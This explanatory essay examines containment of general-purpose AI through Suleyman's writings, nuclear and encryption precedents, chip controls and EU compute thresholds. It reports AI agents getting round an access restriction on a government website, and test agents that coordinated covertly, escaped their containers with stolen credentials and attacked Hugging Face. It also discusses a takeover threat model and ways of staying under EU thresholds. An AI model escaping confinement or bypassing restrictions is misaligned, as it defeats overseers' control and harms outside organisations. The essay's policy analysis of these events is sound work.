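# Containment and Its Alternatives in the Governance of General-Purpose AI

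## What it means to contain a technology

Containment means governing a technology by limiting who can develop, possess or use it, and by keeping the ability to restrict or stop it. The word was used earlier in American policy towards the Soviet Union and in nuclear power (Axios, *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023). It became common in debates about artificial intelligence largely through Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. In 2023 he published *The Coming Wave* with the writer Michael Bhaskar and urged governments to license powerful AI systems.

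Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an extract from the book, defines containment as an "overarching ability" to control technologies, limit them and, where necessary, shut them down, whether they are in development or already in use. By this definition, a government can ban a technology without containing it, if people can still make or copy it where the ban does not apply. Suleyman uses the term "containment problem" to mean that inventors soon lose control over what happens to their inventions. For example, Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping the blind, but most buyers wanted it for music, and refrigerator makers damaged the ozone layer without intending to. Suleyman expects the need for containment to grow with a technology's power, because powerful technologies spread into more areas of life.

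General-purpose AI consists of models that can do many tasks and that developers can build into many products. The language model behind a chatbot may also write software, search a database and handle part of a company's accounts. Proposals for containing such models differ considerably in what they are meant to prevent, and using the word "containment" for all of them tends to hide the difference.

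### Stopping, limiting and confining

Some proposals would stop development entirely. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) asks governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance, without waiting for another warning incident. ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, makes the same demand in *Superintelligent AI*, citing a risk of human extinction. Milder proposals would slow development or attach a condition to it. "If we can't align it we should not build it," Suleyman said in an interview reported in December by The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Aligning a system means making it act reliably in people's interests.

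Other proposals accept that someone will build the system, but they try to keep the capability from spreading to more actors. This form of containment is called nonproliferation. Examples include American restrictions on exporting the most advanced chips to China and a developer's decision to keep a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, on its own servers. Such policies work only if those who hold the capability are trustworthy and everyone else either accepts the arrangement or lacks the means to upset it.

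Confinement applies to a system that is already running. The operator limits what the system can reach, monitors what it does and can halt it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, used "contain" in this sense in a post of 10 October 2026: "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Satya Nadella's AI safety plan*, 2026). He compared the measure to an emergency brake that an authorised person could use to pause a model in the middle of a task. The approach separates what a model can work out from what it is authorised to do. In an example from Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls*, a company might let a model recommend a transaction but not approve or execute one. The controls sit outside the model, so they do not depend on it following its safety instructions.

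Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. A firm could confine its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) and then publish the underlying model for anyone to download. An export control could keep chips out of a rival country but have no effect on an agent that escapes from a data centre at home.

### What gives AI planetary reach

AI's reach is planetary in the sense that a few places produce the most capable models, copies cost almost nothing, people use the models across borders, and a single model serves many purposes. *The AI power paradox*, an essay by Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer (2023), describes all four features. Of these, only the concentration of production makes containment easier.

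Cost had concentrated AI development in a few companies. According to Suleyman and Bremmer's essay, the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, and the vast majority of countries lacked the money and expertise to compete for leadership. Outside China, a handful of companies decided what the models could do and who had access to them, so an authority that wanted to slow development would have had few firms to deal with. But Suleyman and Bremmer thought smaller players might overtake the leading firms as barriers to entry fell.

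A finished model is hard to control because it is a file that can be copied. Llama-1, a language model from Facebook's parent company Meta, leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in March 2023. Others can also match a model's performance without copying it. Three years after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so controlling chips is much less effective once training ends. If a company keeps the file secret and lets customers use the model only over the internet, they have no file to copy, although a thief may still steal it and a competitor may still build an equally good model.

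The essay's strongest claim is that, because AI spreads so easily, "its governance can have no gaps" and regulation in some countries achieves little while others have none. This is plausible for harms that a model released in one country could cause in any other, such as helping someone make a pathogen. It is much less plausible for unfair hiring decisions or faulty diagnostic tools, because a country can protect its residents from these by regulating how AI is used at home.

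Generality increases the drawbacks of any restriction. The system that drives a car can drive a tank, and an application built to diagnose diseases might be able to create one. A rule that keeps such a model out of circulation also takes away its useful applications, which gives many law-abiding people a reason to oppose the rule or get around it. Suleyman and Bremmer concede that earlier technologies had some of these characteristics, but they claim that AI is the first to combine them all.

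### Misuse and loss of control

The case for containment also depends on whether it is meant to prevent misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, or loss of control, in which an AI system does harm while acting outside the authority of the people responsible for it.

In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns about the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Within a year, he says, these models may be so capable that releasing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people, because users can strip out the safeguards and then seek help with, for instance, a biological weapon. Russell thinks nobody can stop software from spreading, so he favors a hardware remedy, a lock that manufacturers build into chips and users cannot remove.

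An incident in Australia shows loss of control on a small scale. In LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan described an OpenAI agent that was looking for information about public spending on medicines. When a government website restricted its access, the agent found another way in. Its task was benign, and nobody had asked it to get past the restriction. The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records.

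*A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) describes a larger case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. Roughly 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed in its own container, were tasked with maximising their score on a benchmark. They built a message board inside an internal software repository, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and combined stolen credentials with a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although they had no instruction to attack outside organisations. Suleyman regards AI systems as "internally hollow", so his alarm does not depend on the agents having wanted anything.

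Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The differences he sees are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. He estimates about a 50% chance of a takeover if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though there is no record of past takeovers to check this estimate against. He recommends slowing down now, while developers and governments put in place the security and oversight they would need to slow down more sharply later.

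Nonproliferation reduces the risk of misuse fairly directly, because each additional holder might be malicious. It does much less about loss of control, because that danger arises first with the developer, who holds the system lawfully and intends no harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in OpenAI's own tests. The relevant measures against loss of control are confinement and, if that fails, a halt to development. Limiting spread still helps, since every additional operator has to confine the system too and some will be careless. Confinement offers little protection against misuse when the person who can stop the system is the one who means to do harm. Russell proposes a lock against malicious users and a separate device for runaway agents, a cryptographic stop code that a model could not crack, disable or delete when copying itself.

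### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024), in "AI's Wave", a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, trace the argument of Suleyman and Bhaskar's book through three of its chapter titles: "Containment Is Not Possible", "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment". About three-quarters of the book argues that containment is impossible.

Suleyman and Bhaskar begin that case by arguing that agricultural, mechanical, chemical and electrical inventions each spread through society in a wave, and that attempts to hold them back failed, with nuclear weapons as a partial exception. They then argue that AI, along with synthetic biology, will be even harder to hold back. AI is general, and enters other technologies much as electricity entered manufacturing. It improves very quickly and operates with increasing autonomy. Its effects are also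 asymmetric, in that a person with a laptop or a local laboratory might cause disruption that once required an army or an industrial base.

Incentives also work against containment. In *The AI power paradox*, Suleyman and Bremmer argue that every nation, corporation and individual will want some version of AI. Washington and Beijing each fear the other's lead more than the technology itself, and both would see a pause as unilateral disarmament. The book adds a psychological obstacle, "pessimism aversion", which is the tendency of political, business and technical elites to avoid dwelling on bad outcomes.

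The natural conclusion is that containment will fail. Suleyman and Bhaskar come close to drawing it, but insist on trying anyway because they consider cheap and general access to such power too dangerous to accept. They describe a narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia, which societies would have to walk indefinitely. This reasoning is weak, because the need expressed by the "must" in the second title is no evidence that anyone can achieve containment. The position becomes more coherent when the book turns to remedies and its aim shrinks to slowing the wave for a while, and in some areas. The historical argument does not rule out delay, which is a much smaller aim than closing a technology down.

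### The ten steps and their critics

The steps run outwards from the engineers who build the technology to the public at large. Sorted by the kind of measure involved, they look rather different:

| Kind of measure | Steps | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on building or holding AI | Choke points; parts of "Government" and "Alliances" | Slow development through scarce inputs such as advanced chips; license advanced systems; negotiate an equivalent of the nuclear treaty |
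| Engineering and inspection | Technical safety; Audits | A very large safety research programme; an off switch; independent checks that safeguards work |
| Institutions and incentives | Makers; Businesses; the rest of "Government" | Critics who build technology themselves; companies that join profit to a social purpose; states with in-house expertise; taxes on automation; retraining |
| Norms and public pressure | Culture; Movements | Open sharing of failures; popular demand for control |
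| Fit between the measures | Coherence | Steps that reinforce one another |

Only the measures in the top row restrict who can build or hold AI, although an off switch is a means of confinement. Business models, professional culture and public movements can at most make restrictions easier to adopt and enforce. Retraining workers is a form of adaptation, a change in society that reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread. The book thus uses "containment" for a whole political programme, and someone who thinks export controls are futile could still support much of it.

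Mitcham and Fuchs find the arguments that containment is impossible compelling and many of the remedies "deeply naive and unrealistic". They object especially to the idea of an Apollo programme for AI safety. Following the economist Richard Nelson, they contrast putting a man on the Moon with raising people out of poverty, and they class international AI safety, like poverty, as a "wicked" problem, with no agreed formulation and no clear point of completion. They question whether any nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent uncontained AI development, and they doubt that the European Union or the United States could serve as a model for the world. They also suspect Suleyman of the pessimism aversion he warns against. They concede that recent moves by European and American legislators can be read as attempts to carry out his steps on government and alliances.

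The question about detection is the most serious, because licences and treaties both depend on someone noticing a breach. The Apollo objection applies to only one step, and safety research could be worth funding even if the problem is never finally solved. Mitcham and Fuchs also expect historians of technology to call the wave metaphor simplistic. That criticism would matter because much of the case that spread is inevitable depends on the metaphor.

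Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that their book may feel "contradictory in its attitude toward technology," but defend the contradiction as the most honest assessment available. They also admit a gap in arguments about what "we" should do with technology, because "there is no functional 'we' here." They propose to build one, which is why the ten steps include culture and movements. The global restrictions therefore depend on a political actor that does not yet exist.

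### Suleyman on containment in 2025 and 2026

Suleyman's more recent statements are mainly about systems that are already running. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) uses "contain" to mean "secure and control". He writes that a system that kept improving itself would have to be contained "constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how this could be done. He proposes building systems that are easier to contain, designed for particular domains such as medicine and with real restrictions on their autonomy.

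In a January 2026 post, Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman distinguished containment from alignment, which people in the industry often mention together. According to NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), he defined containment as the ability to set boundaries on a system and restrict its agency. Alignment concerns whether the system reflects human values. He put containment first because, he argued, alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely".

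The Hugging Face attack gave the argument a concrete example. In his September essay on model welfare, Suleyman criticised Anthropic for training Claude to treat its own consciousness as an open question, and argued that a system which believed it had rights might be impossible to control. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models the same month. The code commits them to accepting human intervention and shutdown, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI boss warns we're 'crossing a threshold'*. Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* quotes Suleyman's summary of the bargain: "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control." The draft states what Microsoft intends, but whether a capable system will stay within its limits is an engineering question, as it was with OpenAI's containers.

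He still supports measures that reach beyond a single company. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports his view that coordination between laboratories would mean telling third parties how capable their models are. In a television interview covered in Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident*, he defended regulation and called the debate about slower development healthy. His December remark about not building what cannot be aligned goes further, towards stopping development. In these statements he talks much less about the book's main worry, that cheap copies would give small groups dangerous power, than about systems escaping their operators.

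These positions call for different instruments, and each instrument suits a particular object of regulation, whether a chip, a model, a company, a use or a whole social system. Controls on chips work only if dangerous AI needs scarce hardware that an authority can track. Licences work only if developers can be identified, and treaties work only if outsiders can detect breaches. An emergency brake works only if the system stays on machines its operator controls. To assess any containment mechanism, one therefore has to ask what properties AI must have for the mechanism to work, and whether AI has them.

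## Two precedents: nuclear material and encryption software

Governments have tried to contain dangerous technologies before. Since 1970 a treaty and an international inspectorate have helped limit nuclear weapons to a few states. In the 1990s the US government tried to stop strong encryption software from spreading abroad, but largely gave up within a decade. The differences between the two cases suggest which properties a technology must have for containment to work.

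### How nuclear control works

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs in nature in a usable form. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Raising that share to the roughly 90% that a bomb needs usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a separate plant has to extract it from the spent fuel.

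Inspectors therefore have something physical to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. These figures allow for losses in processing.

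The legal basis for controlling nuclear material is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to open all its nuclear material to inspection. In exchange, the five are supposed to move towards disarmament.

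Each state first declares what nuclear material it holds and how its facilities are designed, and gives notice of transfers. Inspectors then check a plant's records against the state's reports, and count, weigh and measure the material to confirm that it is there. The IAEA's 2024 brochure on safeguards compares this to a bank audit. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, because traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal work that the state never declared. In 2023 the agency covered 1,367 facilities and other locations with 848 staff and about €190 million.

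Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common lists of goods to control.

For two decades, inspectors under this system were good at checking what states declared but poor at finding anything undeclared. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, part of it hidden within its declared nuclear programme. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors information on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, short-notice access to buildings, and the right to collect samples outside declared sites.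 By June 2024, 142 states had brought it into force. Proving that a country has no secret programme remains slow. The agency has reached that conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others, according to a statement by the European Union (2026).

### What nuclear control achieved and what it cost

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy predicted that, without a ban on nuclear tests, there might be ten nuclear-armed nations by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy’s news conference this evening*, from the news digest Realtime1960s. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons at the time. There are now nine nuclear-armed states, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), in which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace institute, summarises its yearbook. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not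 recognise India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea as nuclear-weapon states.

The treaty and its inspectors deserve only part of the credit for the limited spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, which gave him a reason to stress the danger, and a partial ban followed within months. Many countries that could have built a bomb had less need of one because they had American protection. SIPRI reports that Germany and several other European states have recently shown interest in adding French and British nuclear arrangements to the American ones, which suggests that restraint has depended heavily on that protection.

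Nuclear control has also done more to limit the number of states with nuclear weapons than the size of their arsenals. Those nine states had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired the following month.

The IAEA's budget is a small part of what it takes to enforce nuclear nonproliferation. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who argue for treating AI as a "normal" technology, write that enforcement has also involved decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

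Iran shows how badly enforcement can go. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and on 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack later that month, and both countries began new strikes in February 2026.

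The IAEA estimated that just before the first attack Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about ten significant quantities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. Inspectors have since returned to the Bushehr power station but to none of the bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but they also interrupted the inspections that outsiders had relied on to track the uranium.

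Political support for the treaty is also weakening. Its review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time in a row (Associated Press, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). Nuclear containment has therefore only partly held, even though inspectors can weigh the material.

### How the controls on encryption failed

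Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American officials feared that strong encryption would help criminals evade the police, and intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. At the start of the 1990s, US law classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed a licence from the State Department. Officials treated posting a program on the internet as export.

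In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for their email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann under the Arms Export Control Act for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The investigation could not bring back the copies already abroad. The export rules treated paper differently from software, so MIT Press could publish PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in 1995. Protesters printed the code of another encryption algorithm, RSA, on T-shirts.

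The government also tried to preserve its access to encrypted communications within the United States. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The scheme was voluntary, and few people wanted a telephone whose calls the government could decrypt. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the access mechanism while still using the encryption.

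Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the licensing rules in court. In *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a federal district judge ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999 and found the licensing rules unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion later that year so that more judges could rehear the case. In April 2000, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

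By then the government had retreated. Executive Order 13026, of 15 November 1996, moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department, which still required licences for many products. In January 2000 the department let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, and let programmers post freely available source code if they notified the government. The courts had put pressure on the rules, but no final appeals ruling had struck them down. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the retreat to both court rulings and executive action. They add that encryption later became the foundation of online banking and commerce.

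The controls had some effect while they lasted. Companies with products to sell and reputations to protect mostly obeyed them. Netscape, for example, shipped a web browser with deliberately weak encryption to foreign customers. But the rules mostly limited the security of ordinary users abroad, whom the government had little reason to worry about, because anyone determined to have strong encryption could download PGP.

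### Five conditions for containment

Five differences between the cases go a long way towards explaining the results:

1. Producers need a scarce physical input. A bomb-maker must obtain enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas a programmer could write encryption software on any computer.
2. Outsiders can detect production. Enrichment takes specialised plants and leaves traces in dust, although Iraq showed that a state can still hide a good deal. Writing or copying a program leaves nothing for an inspector to find.
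3. Few people have a legitimate use for what is controlled. Almost every country uses nuclear technology, but only a few of those uses involve material that could go into a weapon, according to the IAEA. Every bank and online shop came to need strong encryption.
4. Making another one does not become much cheaper. Each new bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material, while each new copy of PGP cost almost nothing.
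5. The major states share an interest in the restriction. Washington and Moscow were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Other governments had much less reason to help the United States keep strong encryption from their own citizens and companies.

Two cases cannot show that all five conditions are necessary, or how to weigh one against another, because the cases differ on all five at once and on other things, such as the American constitution's protection of speech. The list is most useful for finding where a proposed control is likely to fail.

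General-purpose AI scores very differently depending on whether the aim is to control the training of the largest models or the running of models that already exist:

| Condition | Training the largest models | Running existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Largely met: huge numbers of advanced chips | Mostly unmet: many models need only modest hardware |
| Detectable production | Partly met: the sites are visible, the computation is not | Unmet outside large data centres |
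| Few legitimate users | Met for developers, though many people want the result | Unmet |
| No falling cost of replication | Unmet for any fixed level of ability | Unmet |
| Shared interest among major states | Doubtful | Doubtful |

### Are chips the uranium of AI?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. They say that the basic techniques are widely known and that adversaries, especially states, can match the leading models within months.

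One reply is that AI chips are far scarcer, and their production far more concentrated, than software ever was. Unlike PGP, they can't be emailed to another country. This is a good reply for the largest models. Their training clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone with eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build such clusters. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim is therefore too strong if it covers training at the frontier.

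But fissile material is part of the bomb, so whoever controls the material controls each additional weapon. Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. They are needed to train a model, but the finished model can spread without them, much as PGP did. Users then need only the hardware to run it, which limits who can use the largest models but hardly limits the use of those that fit on a laptop.

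Containment also becomes harder as a technology needs fewer resources. Toner imagines nuclear technology improving so much that a bomb needs less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first the authorities could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but Toner thinks AI has, since what once took a world-class cluster can often run a couple of years later on a good gaming chip. A regime aimed at a fixed level of ability would have to become steadily more invasive to achieve the same result.

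Kapoor and Narayanan see this as a central contrast with nuclear weapons, where governments did not have to rebuild the regime every few years. They somewhat understate how much inspections had to change after Iraq. Still, those changes dealt with better concealment of the same material. An AI regime would have to deal with both concealment and a threshold that keeps falling.

Dangerous training is also harder to detect than the size of the sites suggests. A cluster of a hundred thousand chips needs a large building and a lot of electricity, so a government would struggle to hide one completely. But the building looks much the same whether the chips are training a dangerous model, training a harmless one or answering customers' questions, and computation leaves no equivalent of plutonium dust. An inspector would need access to the chips or the operator's records, and so would depend on the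 kind of cooperation that Iran withdrew.

Regulators may have only a few AI developers to deal with, but AI's many lawful users are likely to resist restrictions, as the software industry resisted the encryption rules. By contrast, very few people outside governments have had a commercial use for weapons-grade uranium.

*Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a 2026 Financial Times column published in the Irish Times, compares AI with nuclear weapons and calls for a disarmament treaty between the United States and China, although it predicts that attempts at regulation will fail. It cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees one arms race between companies and another between the two countries. He thinks Washington leaves its companies unregulated largely because of the race with China, so the two governments would have to reach an agreement before Washington would regulate them.

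The nuclear precedent is somewhat encouraging, since the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nonproliferation while pointing thousands of warheads at each other. But they were asking other countries to forgo a weapon that both of them kept. The United States and China might accept a similar bargain to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Limits on training the most powerful models would be harder to agree on, because each government would have to restrain its own leading companies and trust that the other was doing the same.

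## How laws define the AI they regulate

Legislators who want to regulate AI have to decide what their rules apply to. This decision determines who must comply, what officials can ask to see, and which dangers the law doesn't cover. A law can regulate uses of AI, models, companies or capabilities, and most laws combine two or more of these.

Legislators often define AI using categories from older law. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that governments treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure because they already have rules for those things. Each category brings its own remedies, such as safety checks before sale for a product or content rules for a platform. The paper proposes instead treating some advanced systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. Someone would still have to define which systems qualify.

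### Uses and services

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, began as a law about uses of AI, sorting systems into tiers by how people use them. The strictest tier bans practices including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have also covered systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

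The tier below the bans covers high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Providers of these systems will have to meet requirements on data quality, transparency and human oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers have postponed the start to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Chatbot providers mainly have to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, and most other uses carry few duties or none. The tiers take little account of a system's capability, so a simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a far more powerful model that writes children's stories is not.

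In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) defend the focus on uses, arguing that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because its uses have no danger in common. Writing children's stories raises concerns about unsuitable content, legal drafting about invented facts and confidentiality, and programming about security flaws. The uses do share technical features, such as the size of the model and the computation behind it, which are easy to measure but often poor indicators of harm. Rules aimed at the model therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They want regulators to trace the whole chain of events that leads to a particular harm and to strengthen constraints outside the AI system too.

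This approach suits a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, because the bank is easy to find and has a lawful business to protect. It is much weaker against the dangers that prompt most calls for containment. A person who wants help with a pathogen will not declare that use, and when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody had chosen that use for them. Later constraints, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA, could still stop the person seeking a pathogen but would do little about the agents.

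China's main rules for generative AI regulate services. The Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. They exempt companies and laboratories that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A provider is responsible for what its service produces and must keep out content the state forbids. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a public chatbot needs official clearance before it launches.

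The Chinese measures have no compute threshold, so a provider cannot avoid them by training a smaller model. But a laboratory could train a very dangerous model and run it internally without being subject to them. That gap makes sense if the main concern is what the public sees and says. Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that Chinese digital law is subordinate to national security and social stability, which in practice means Communist Party control.

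### Models and the EU's compute thresholds

The EU added its rules on general-purpose models relatively late, as Risse notes, when generative AI was outpacing a law designed for narrower systems. The added chapter covers models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that wording is open to dispute, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. The threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech falls outside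 the chapter because it can perform only a narrow task.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

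Stricter rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or whose impact the European Commission judges equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that lawmakers left unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Commission counts loss of control over a model among the systemic risks. Models in this class get no exemption for being released openly.

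A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the size of the data set.

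The legal class is meant to cover whichever models are the most capable at the time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that its membership may change as the technology advances and society adapts. The numerical trigger of 10^25, however, stays the same until the Commission amends it. As training runs grow, the trigger covers models further and further behind the frontier, while better training methods let models below it do what once required a model above it.

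### A model just under the threshold

Suppose a company estimates that it used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, and releases the model's weights. The estimate is below the 10^25 threshold, so the company has only the Article 53 duties. But the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

If the company later spends another 3 × 10^24 FLOP on fine-tuning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission. The guidelines treat everything a provider does after the first large training run as development of the same model. The count also includes the computation used to generate private training data, even data the company throws away.

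The result changes if a different company does the extra training. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as exceptional. Here a third is about 2.7 × 10^24, so a modifier could use 2.5 × 10^24 and bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25 without reaching the one-third threshold. The original company did not do the extra training, so neither company would clearly have the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. Removing only the safeguards would take far less compute.

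A developer can also improve a model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model's total includes the computation used to produce private examples for it, but not the computation used to train the stronger model. A model could therefore gain much of the ability of one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and remain below the threshold.

Finally, suppose an operator gives the model a hundred times more computation for each question without training it further. The model can then write out longer chains of reasoning, try several approaches and check its answers. It may solve problems that it could not solve before, even though its weights are the same. The Commission's account of training compute covers work done before deployment, including training a model to reason. It does not mention computation at run time, so the extra computation apparently does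 not count.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, anticipated this problem when reasoning models were new. He argued that the threshold might miss the real source of their abilities unless someone stretched the phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far". The Commission could still designate the model in the example, but would first have to notice it. Caputo expected officials with limited resources to rely heavily on the numerical cutoff, even though it is legally only a presumption.

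### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

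The summer's escapes from test environments raised doubts about the definition. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exclusion might cover the attack on Hugging Face. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

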